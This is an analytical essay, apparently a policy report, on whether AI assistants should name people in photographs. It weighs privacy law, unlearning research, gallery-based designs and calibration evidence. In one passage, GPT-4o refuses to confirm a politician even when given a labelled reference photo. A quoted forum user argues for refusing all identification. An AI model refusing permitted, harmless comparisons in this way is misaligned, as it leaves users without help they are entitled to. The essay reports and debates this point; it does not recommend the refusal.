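These leaks are a reason to design the refusals carefully, but a weaker reason to refuse to name anyone. The worst leak occurs only if the assistant confirms or rejects guesses about private people, and it can decline to do that.

### Lookalikes and the nearly famous

Private people sometimes look like famous ones, and celebrities are so rare in ordinary snapshots that even a small error rate can make most returned names wrong. In a New York Times report republished by the Deccan Herald, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI said that GPT-4V might invent a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous". It might also mistake one well-known technology executive for another.

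Supporters of naming reply that an assistant can withhold a name unless it is nearly certain. Facebook's alt text software followed a similar rule, requiring 80% confidence to mention most things in a photo and up to 98% for sensitive descriptions. Facebook also tried giving users the confidence figures, but users found them "cumbersome and hard to interpret", so it began each description with "Image may contain" instead.

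Hedged wording probably offers less protection when an assistant names a person than when it names an object. If an assistant wrongly says a picture may contain a bicycle, nobody is hurt. But if it wrongly says that a man photographed hitting a waiter may be a particular actor, viewers may blame the actor for the assault, and the actor's fans may go looking for the man in the photo. An assistant that refused to name anyone would avoid this mistake, though human viewers could still make it.

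### Does the line move outward?

Another forum user replied to the complaint about GPT-4V by asking who counts as a prominent public figure and who would be responsible for deciding. The user concluded that refusing to identify anyone was the simplest and most effective way to keep the models safe.

Museums can manage without a precise rule for whom to name because their staff can think about each picture. The Chicago museum's collection had about 2,500 pieces, according to *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, while Facebook's users uploaded 350 million images a day. Even the museum's short list of "clearly recognizable" figures includes Anne Kaplan, whom far fewer people would recognise than Madonna. A company at Facebook's scale has to turn that kind of judgement into a rule, which it can later loosen for commercial reasons.

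Opponents' best recent example is Meta's glasses. Citing a New York Times report, MacRumors (2026) wrote that Meta was considering whom the glasses should recognise. Options included people the wearer already knew through a Meta platform and strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. Including those strangers would make "public" much broader than fame, since a public account is a privacy setting that a teenager or a small bakery might choose. According to MacRumors, Meta had also planned to introduce the feature at a conference for blind people before offering it more widely. Blind people's needs are no less real for this, but the plan helps explain why critics suspect that a company may use accessibility to win acceptance for a general product.

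Meta hadn't released the face-recognition feature for its smart glasses by June 2026. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) describes a WIRED investigation that found code for the feature in Meta's phone app, apparently switched off. Meta said it was still exploring the technology. According to Constantin, Meta removed the code a day after the report and denied that the timing was related.

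Months earlier, in an April letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), 75 organisations, including advocates for survivors of domestic violence, had urged Meta to abandon the plan. The Electronic Privacy Information Center warned US regulators that the glasses could identify people at protests, places of worship and medical clinics (EPIC, *WIRED: Meta Is Warned That Facial Recognition Glasses Will Arm Sexual Predators*, 2026). These groups objected to recognition of people in general, but their warnings also apply to an assistant that names only presidents and film stars if it makes the broader product more likely.

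The history so far doesn't show that naming celebrities leads companies to loosen their limits on face recognition. Google, Microsoft and Facebook ran systems that recognised faces, and each closed or restricted one between 2021 and 2025. Meta then returned to the idea of face recognition with its glasses, less than five years after deleting Facebook's face data. Companies have both tightened and loosened their limits, apparently in response to law, criticism and new products, and nothing suggests that naming celebrities was the cause.

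### What the law requires

Be My Eyes wrote in 2023 that identification "raises a lot of very complicated legal issues". The three most relevant laws were not written with chat assistants in mind.

| Law | Are public figures exempt? | Does it reach a general model with no gallery? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act | No | Unsettled |
| Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Not as a group, but an exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves | Unsettled, but more likely if the maker offers to identify people |
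| The EU AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping for face databases | No, but collecting pictures of chosen people may count as targeted | Probably not |

Under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, a private company must inform a person in writing and get a written release before it obtains a "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company. The Act excludes government bodies, many financial institutions and some medical data, but it has no exclusion for celebrities, so they can sue like anyone else.

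The Act excludes photographs, but courts have let people sue over face scans that companies made from them. A company that keeps no gallery of faces may still need consent, because the consent rule covers obtaining a scan as well as storing it. The maker of a chat model could argue that its software never measures a face separately and only turns patches of a picture into numbers. Whether those numbers count as a scan of face geometry appears to be an open question.

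A 2024 federal appeals court ruling, *Zellmer v. Meta*, may protect the makers of assistants from some claims under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Facebook had computed "face signatures" from photographs of people who didn't use the site, to check whether they matched any users. The court held that the Act didn't cover those signatures because they couldn't identify anyone. By the same reasoning, a stranger whom an assistant can't name may have no claim, but a celebrity whom it names correctly may have a stronger one because the software could identify her. Illinois state courts don't have to follow the ruling.

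Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person unless an exception applies. A photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow identification. Explicit consent is one exception, but a user who asks about a news photograph can't get it from the politician pictured. The GDPR doesn't apply to dead people's data, so Article 9 wouldn't stop an assistant from naming Alan Turing.

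European regulators interpret the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" narrowly, so it may not cover facial recognition of public figures. In its 2023 guidelines on police use of facial recognition, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that someone who publishes a photograph hasn't thereby made public the biometric data that software derives from it. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million over a database built from photographs on the open web. That case doesn't decide how the law treats a chat model, though, because Clearview kept a searchable gallery.

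Much may depend on the maker's purpose. A company that trains its assistant to refuse all identification can argue that it processes faces only to describe pictures. That argument is harder to make if the assistant names public figures, because it has to try to identify people to find the famous ones. Not having a gallery may not help the company much either. In a 2024 opinion, the Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and asked regulators to consider how likely it is that someone could extract the data by querying the model. A model that correctly names a face would seem to have trouble passing that test.

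The GDPR also lets member states make exemptions for journalism. These could cover a newspaper that identifies a minister in a photograph, but it's unclear whether they would cover the company whose assistant suggested the name.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV. The ban makes no exception for images of public figures. However, the European Commission explained in its 2025 guidelines that a search for pictures of particular people is targeted, so a provider that collected photographs of a fixed list of actors would probably fall outside the ban, although the GDPR would still apply.

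The Commission treats a database as a collection organised so that a computer can search it quickly. The ban probably doesn't cover a chat model, because a chat model isn't obviously a database. The Commission also says the ban doesn't cover collections of faces used only for training if they don't identify the people in them. But a chat model's training pictures often have captions with names, so they don't clearly qualify for this exemption. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

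Reading a name from a caption or a shirt involves no face scan, so it raises far fewer questions under all three laws. The GDPR's ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

### Where the two sides really differ

Both sides could probably agree that naming a president at a press conference does little harm and that naming a stranger on a train can do a lot. They disagree about the people and situations in between.

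Supporters and opponents disagree about how much blind users would gain. A new diary study could record every time a participant wanted a name, and whether the person was a friend, a public figure or a stranger. If most requests concerned friends and relatives, an exception for public figures would help less than King's example suggests. If many concerned people in the news, Be My Eyes' compromise of describing people without naming them would leave many requests unmet.

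The two sides also make different assumptions about harassers. Some assistants already name famous people, so their makers could publish how many complaints they receive from people the assistant named, correctly or not. A cluster of complaints from minor actors and local journalists would support a much narrower exception than "public figures". A low number of complaints would be weaker evidence for a broad exception, since people often don't know that an assistant has named them.

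Researchers could also test the worry that companies that allow assistants to name celebrities will later let them name more people, but this would take several years. They could save each company's written policy and check how it changes. Published criteria would make any change easier to spot.

Some opponents consider it an intrusion to run recognition on a private person's face at all, even if the system takes a fraction of a second, stores nothing and returns no name. Many supporters see no harm if nobody learns anything about her. Better data won't settle this disagreement, which matters less for a chat model that processes her face anyway and much more for glasses that would check everyone in the street.

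## Which safeguards of the older services could an assistant adopt?

Between them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google relied on six safeguards: a fixed list, an opt-out, customer vetting, a limit to professional content, a match threshold and human review. Each depended on something the provider or its customer controlled or knew, and an assistant's maker often has no equivalent.

| Safeguard | What made it work | Does that hold for an assistant? | Nearest substitute |
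|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The provider chose every name | No, the model learns faces from its training data | A separate gallery that the assistant consults |
| Opt-out | There was one entry to delete | No, many links in the model can lead to a person | Deleting the gallery entry and refusing to name anyone from memory |
| Customer vetting | Customers were companies with a stated purpose | Only for business customers | A cap on lookups by each user |
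| Professional content only | Customers mostly submitted footage they owned | No, users upload anything | Checking whether someone has already published the photograph |
| Match threshold | The software produced a score for each comparison | Barely, a number written by a model is a poor guide | The gallery's own score |
| Human review | An editor knew the material | Seldom, users ask because they don't know | Showing a reference photograph with the name |

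### A fixed list, and a gallery as a tool

Google could read through its list of celebrities, but an assistant's maker can't print out the names its model knows.

Fame is a rough guide to whose faces an assistant may recognise. *NAMESAKES* (2026) took 1,269 names from Wikipedia and tested how well image generators had memorised the people's faces. The more views a person's page had, the closer the generated face tended to be to the real one. This is only indirect evidence about assistants, because image generators go from a name to a face, while assistants go from a face to a name.

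Fame can be a poor guide to whether a model will name a particular person. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports four attempts by an open model, InternVL3.5-14B, to name the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. The model named him once, said twice that it couldn't identify him and once called him Paul Walker, an American actor. If someone compiled a list of celebrities by testing such a model, whether a person made the list would depend on the photograph used.

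A maker can get a fixed list back by separating conversation from identification. It trains the assistant never to name anyone from its own memory of faces, and gives it a tool that searches a gallery. When a user asks who is in a photograph, the system works in three steps:

1. Software detects the faces and sends the tool a crop of each one, or only of the face the user asked about.
2. The tool searches the gallery for each face, as the older services did. It returns either the name, the score and the position of the face, or "no match".
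3. The assistant passes on the name, or describes the person without one.

The maker can then decide who goes on the list, publish the rule for inclusion and add newly famous people without retraining the model. The tool would probably also compare faces better. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), dedicated face recognisers clearly outperformed general vision models on standard tests of whether two pictures show the same person.

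Researchers have built systems that contain parts of this design. In *FusionAgent* (2026), a multimodal model checks whether the face in a video is visible and close enough, calls recognition tools one at a time, and then gives the person's identity. *Boosting Entity-aware Image Captioning with Multi-modal Knowledge Graph* (2021) describes a captioning system for news photographs that uses an external store of 126,295 names and pictures. The researchers collected the names of people, organisations, objects and buildings from news articles, and took the first image from each one's Wikipedia page.

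Both systems show that a model can draw on an outside source to identify people, but their builders wanted to improve recognition and captions rather than limit whom a model may name. The captioning store would be a poor safeguard as it stands, because it could include a crime victim who has a Wikipedia page.

The gallery also has a legal drawback. A maker that computes a face vector for every person in a photograph and searches for a match can hardly claim to process faces only to describe pictures. Sending only the face the user asked about would reduce the number of strangers scanned, but not to zero.

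### Opting out of a trained model

A chat model has no separate entry for each person that its maker could delete when someone opts out. Retraining it without that person's pictures would be very expensive, so researchers are looking for ways to remove selected knowledge from a finished model, an approach they call *machine unlearning*.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), who also built the MultiPriv benchmark, tested in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* whether unlearning can remove everything a model has learned about a person. They invented 60 people, gave each one 24 images and a set of personal records, and taught these people to six open models. They then used seven unlearning methods to remove either one or five of them, and asked the models about the removed people both directly and indirectly, for example by combining a photograph with a clue about a relative.

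The table gives some of their results for removing five people from two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model. Each figure is the share of questions the model still answered correctly. MMUnlearner and R2MU are two of the seven methods, and the MMUnlearner rows use the version that alters only the language part of the model.

| Model | Removed people, asked directly | Removed people, pieced together from clues | The other 55, asked directly |
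|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before unlearning | 99% | 71% | 100% |
| 4B, after MMUnlearner | 45% | 76% | 94% |
| 8B, before unlearning | 99% | 71% | 100% |
| 8B, after MMUnlearner | 14% | 33% | 64% |
| 8B, after R2MU | 9% | 36% | 8% |

On the smaller model, MMUnlearner halved the direct answers, but the indirect route worked as well as before. On the larger model, it removed much more, but also damaged information about people who were supposed to be retained. R2MU erased the model's information about nearly everyone.

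The direction of the question also mattered. After MMUnlearner, the smaller model could supply a fact about a removed person in 40% of the cases it had previously got right. When the researchers gave it the fact and asked whose it was, it still named the person every time. Naming a person from a fact is closer to what an assistant does when it identifies a face.

On the smallest model, three versions of MMUnlearner cut direct answers but raised the share of picture pairs that the model labeled as the same person from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5%. Every pair in that test did show the same person, so part of the rise may only reflect a greater tendency to answer yes.

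Removing five people usually left more behind than removing one, with worse results in 16 of 20 comparisons across five models and four kinds of question. A real opt-out list could have hundreds of names, added at different times.

Invented people are an imperfect substitute for film stars, who appear in thousands of a model's training captions. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) criticises leading unlearning benchmarks that use invented people because the models never properly memorised those people. This criticism applies less to Sun and colleagues' work, because their Qwen models answered almost all direct questions correctly before unlearning.

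*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence on real faces. The researchers used photographs of ten people from VGGFace2, a public collection of face images, and tried to make a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, forget some of them and still recognize the rest. After they applied NPO, a common method, the model named the people it was meant to forget in only 1% of its answers to the usual question. It named them in 61% when the researchers reworded the question, and said yes in 99% when asked whether the picture showed that person. It had also mostly stopped naming the people it was meant to remember.

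Jia and colleagues attribute this to which part of the model is changed. Most methods alter the part that writes text, so it learns to avoid a word while the part that processes images still tells the face apart. Their own method changes only the image part. Afterward, the model named or confirmed the removed people in fewer than 4% of answers, however the question was put, and the others in over 99%. This is a much better result, but the method also trained the model on the people who were not removed, whom it had named in about 81% of answers before training. The test therefore provides little evidence about the many other faces the model may recognize.

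Unlearning can also make a model give a wrong name in place of the right one, which would leave an actor who asked to be forgotten no better off. Jia and colleagues first train the model on captions in which another name or noun replaces the original. After this stage alone, 87% of the model's answers about the removed faces had no basis in the picture. A second stage, which rewards the model for using a more general word instead, reduced that to about 1%.

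Some people may want only partial protection. An actor might object to software that recognises her in the street but be glad for an assistant to discuss her films. *SIEVE* (2026) proposes a method meant to suppress chosen facts about a person while keeping permitted ones. It adapts a benchmark of 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities so that the same photograph can come with one question the model should still answer and another it shouldn't.

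A cruder remedy is a *name-level block*. Software checks each draft answer against a list of people who have opted out, and stops the answer if one of their names appears. A maker can add a name in minutes without touching the model, and the block also stops the assistant from giving that name to a lookalike. But it has obvious gaps:

- It misses descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the actor who played the detective's sister".
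- It misses yes-or-no questions, because the word "yes" contains no name. Jia and colleagues found that knowledge often survives there.
- It catches everyone who shares the name, so the maker would have to apply it only to questions about faces.

An assistant that identifies people only through a gallery tool, and refuses to name anyone from memory, has little need for unlearning because the refusal already covers every face. The maker can honour an opt-out by deleting the person's gallery entry, which leaves them as well protected as any stranger. That protection depends on how reliably the assistant refuses, and in OpenAI's test GPT-4V refused more than 98% of the time. A block on the person's name could catch some of the remaining cases.

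### Vetting companies is easier than vetting the public

Vetting suits an assistant that a company builds for its own staff. A broadcaster that wants to ask questions of its archive in ordinary language can fill in the same kind of form as it would for an older service and name one use. The model's maker could switch on the gallery for that product alone, as Google did for a single project. Vetting is less effective if the product is open to the public, because the maker has checked only the developer, not the users.

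Microsoft customers have to register and pass a vetting process before they can use celebrity recognition. Few people would do that just to learn who is in a news photograph. An assistant's maker could instead cap the number of faces each account can look up in a day. The cap could allow the handful of lookups a curious reader needs and still hinder someone searching thousands of street photographs for one actor. It wouldn't stop a harasser who has only one photograph, and a determined person could open several accounts.

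BSR warned that Google had little insight into how customers used its service. An assistant's maker has more, because the assistant receives the question along with the picture. A user who asks "Who is she, and where does she live?" reveals a purpose that a request for only a name would hide, and the assistant could decline for that reason. But users would soon learn to ask only for the name, and a maker that keeps and reads conversations to look for patterns intrudes on everyone else's privacy.

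### Judging where a photograph came from

Google Cloud could limit its feature to professional media content because its customers were media companies that signed a contract. An assistant would have to infer from the picture itself whether it came from professional media. Studio lighting or an agency's watermark might suggest that it did, but these are weak signs because phones take sharp pictures and anyone can crop out a street or add a watermark.

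The distinction also fits chat assistants badly. It would allow a lookup on a paparazzo's professional picture of an actor leaving a clinic, but not on a fan's blurred snapshot of a governor giving a speech. Google's rule was useful mainly because professional films and broadcasts contain many celebrities and relatively few private moments. An assistant could try to judge the occasion instead, and allow a lookup only if the person seems to be performing or speaking in public. It would sometimes be wrong, since a wedding speech can look much like a campaign speech.

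A more reliable test is whether the photograph is already public. The assistant could search the web for copies of it and, if a news page names the person in a caption, report the name and the source. This requires no face comparison. It would protect a stranger just photographed on a train and would help with most news photographs, but it would not help the fan at the rally, whose picture is new. The assistant would also repeat wrong captions, and the test would not protect people whose private pictures have been leaked.

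### Can a stated confidence replace the match threshold?

An assistant can produce a number if a user asks how sure it is, but the model writes that number as text, like the rest of its answer.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy. The study gave two small open models 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, in a clean version and 18 damaged ones. The average stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, stayed between 87% and 90% in every version. On very dark pictures its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%. The other model, SmolVLM, usually gave no confidence number.

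Ferdous also recorded the average probability that the model gave to the pieces of its answer as it wrote them, which users don't see. For both this hidden probability and the model's stated confidence, he measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On the clean pictures, the result was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for the hidden probability. A maker could therefore set a threshold for the hidden probability and withhold any name that falls below it.

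The hidden probability would be an unreliable threshold for faces. It scored only 0.62 on very dark pictures, which could be chance, and such pictures are common because people take a lot of photographs in bars and at concerts. The experiment involved two small models and no people. A model could also assign a high probability to a celebrity's name when shown a stranger who resembles her.

Larger models have shown the same overconfidence. Ferdous cites a 2025 test in which GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all since replaced, remained overconfident as the pictures got worse. The models were also better calibrated when they refused more often, which supports letting an assistant decline.

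Training may help, though the evidence is mixed. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state separately how sure it is of what it sees and of its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested a model trained this way by varying the reasoning that came before the stated confidence. The model's confidence in what it saw barely changed in 70 to 79% of cases, compared with 64 to 73% before the training. If stated confidence hardly depends on the reasoning, it isn't a reliable sign of mistakes in that reasoning.

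Models also differ in how readily they give "unknown" as an answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested language models on people's names, without pictures. Some models answered "unknown" for obscure people, while others always wrote a confident biography. Returning no name was built into the older services, but it can't be taken for granted in a chat model.

In the most direct test, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, showed nine open models pairs of faces and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that both showed the same person. They used the ratings as similarity scores, and dropped one model because it only ever gave two different numbers.

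On a standard test set with many pictures of each person, the best model recognised 98% of true pairs at a threshold that accepted one in ten false pairs. At a threshold that accepted only one in 1,000 false pairs, the best model recognised 26% of true pairs, and about half of the eight models gave numbers too coarse to set such a threshold. On a second set, with fewer pictures per person, the best model recognised 1.4% of true pairs even when one in 100 false pairs was accepted. On that set, the most accurate model had an equal error rate (the point where false matches and misses are equally common) of 21% for Asian faces and 35% for African faces.

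Searching a gallery is harder than comparing two pictures. If a system wrongly matches a stranger to any one entry with probability *f*, and the gallery has *N* entries, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

assuming that the comparisons are independent. With *f* at one in 1,000 and a gallery of 1,000 names, a stranger has a 63% chance of getting somebody's name. To keep the risk to one in 1,000 with a list of 5,000 names, *f* has to be about one in 5 million. Numbers from 0 to 100 are far too coarse for that. All these models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better, but a maker that wants a real threshold should take the score from a dedicated face recogniser.

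Human review is even harder to adopt, because a person who asks an assistant for a name usually can't check the answer the way an archivist with a cast list can. If the developer's staff checked each lookup, the process would be slow and they would see users' private pictures. The assistant could instead show the gallery's reference photograph beside the name, with a link to a page about the person, so that the user can compare the photograph with their own picture. A blind user might ask a sighted volunteer to compare them.

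### One photograph, three designs

A user uploads a photograph from a campaign event and asks, "Who are these two people?" A member of parliament is speaking at a lectern. The man beside her, holding a spare microphone, is a local volunteer with no public role.

| Design | The politician | The volunteer | Errors it can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names people from memory | Probably named, if she appears in many captions | "I don't know", or a false name | Confusing her with a colleague, or turning him into someone who often appears beside her |
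| Always refuses | Described, not named | Described, not named | Withholding a harmless name, or occasionally failing to refuse |
| Calls a vetted gallery | Named if she is listed and the match is strong | "No match" | Missing her, matching him to a lookalike, or filling the gap from memory |

The model that names people from memory makes its most worrying mistake with the volunteer. If captions of similar pictures often mention the politician's husband, the model may give the volunteer his name because of where the volunteer is standing. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* gives some reason to expect this, because the general vision models it tested relied partly on a face's surroundings when comparing pictures.

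The assistant that always refuses can still describe the two people and read out the party slogan on the lectern. Depending on its maker's rule, it could also read out the politician's name if the lectern shows it. Its main fault is that it leaves the user without the name of someone who is speaking in public. It may refuse even if the user adds the politician's official portrait, labelled with her name, and asks whether she is the woman on the stage. *MMPB* (2025) found that GPT-4o answered "Unknown" to that kind of question, even with a labelled reference picture. When asked why, the model cited its safety training. That explanation is plausible, but the model's answer isn't evidence for it, because a model can't reliably report how its maker trained it.

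In the third design, the tool receives two cropped faces without the stage or the slogan, so where the volunteer is standing can't affect the result. The tool finds the politician if its maker lists politicians. Google's rule, which covered actors and athletes, didn't include them. A hand in front of her mouth or harsh stage lighting could push her score below the threshold, and the assistant would then have to say that it found no match.

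As the formula shows, the volunteer is safe only if the threshold is strict enough for the size of the gallery. The assistant can also make a new kind of mistake by attaching the tool's two results, one name and one "no match", to the wrong people. To avoid this, it needs the position of the face as well as the name. It must also leave the volunteer unnamed, even if it could guess a name from its own memory or the setting. If the user then asks, "Is he her husband?", it has to decline whether or not the guess is right.

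The tool scanned the volunteer's face because the user's question required it. If the user had asked only about the woman at the lectern, the assistant could have sent the tool only her face.

The gallery works best for this photograph because the user learns the politician's name and the volunteer is better protected than in the first design. This depends on a strict threshold and consistent refusal. With a loose threshold, the gallery could misname the volunteer more often than a cautious model working from memory.

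### Would refused users simply go elsewhere?

BSR's warning that refused customers can go to a provider with weaker controls also applies to assistants. If refused users do switch, safeguards burden users without protecting anyone.

Users can largely go elsewhere to identify very famous people, for instance to Gemini or Amazon's open service. Someone with a reasonably good computer can run an open model without an account. The small open model in Jia and colleagues' experiment, before they changed it, named the right person in roughly 80% of its answers. That figure overstates the model's ability, because the researchers chose the ten people partly with a model's help, and InternVL3.5's failures show that not every free model can do this reliably. Still, an assistant's maker can't keep a film star's name from someone who wants it, and refusing to give a president's name may even send users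 to a model that gets it wrong.

The objection is weaker for people of modest fame. Small models have probably learned fewer of their faces than leading assistants have, so a refused user has fewer alternatives. If the best-informed assistants refuse to help the man in the bar who photographs a woman from an old television series, he may not look further. He could use a face search engine such as PimEyes, which doesn't depend on fame, but he would have to know it exists and make the effort to use it, and he may lose interest before then. Nobody seems to have measured how many users give up after a refusal.

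For private people, the danger comes mostly from name badges, letters and other clues. Sun and colleagues found in their MultiPriv tests that safeguards varied with the language and the type of information. A user whom one assistant refuses has many alternatives, and could well succeed with another assistant or by asking the same one in Chinese.

The objection is therefore strongest when naming someone does the least harm. It supports letting an assistant name people whom any search would identify, but it gives a maker little reason to let the assistant name the supporting actor, because the maker's own model may be one of the few that can identify that person.
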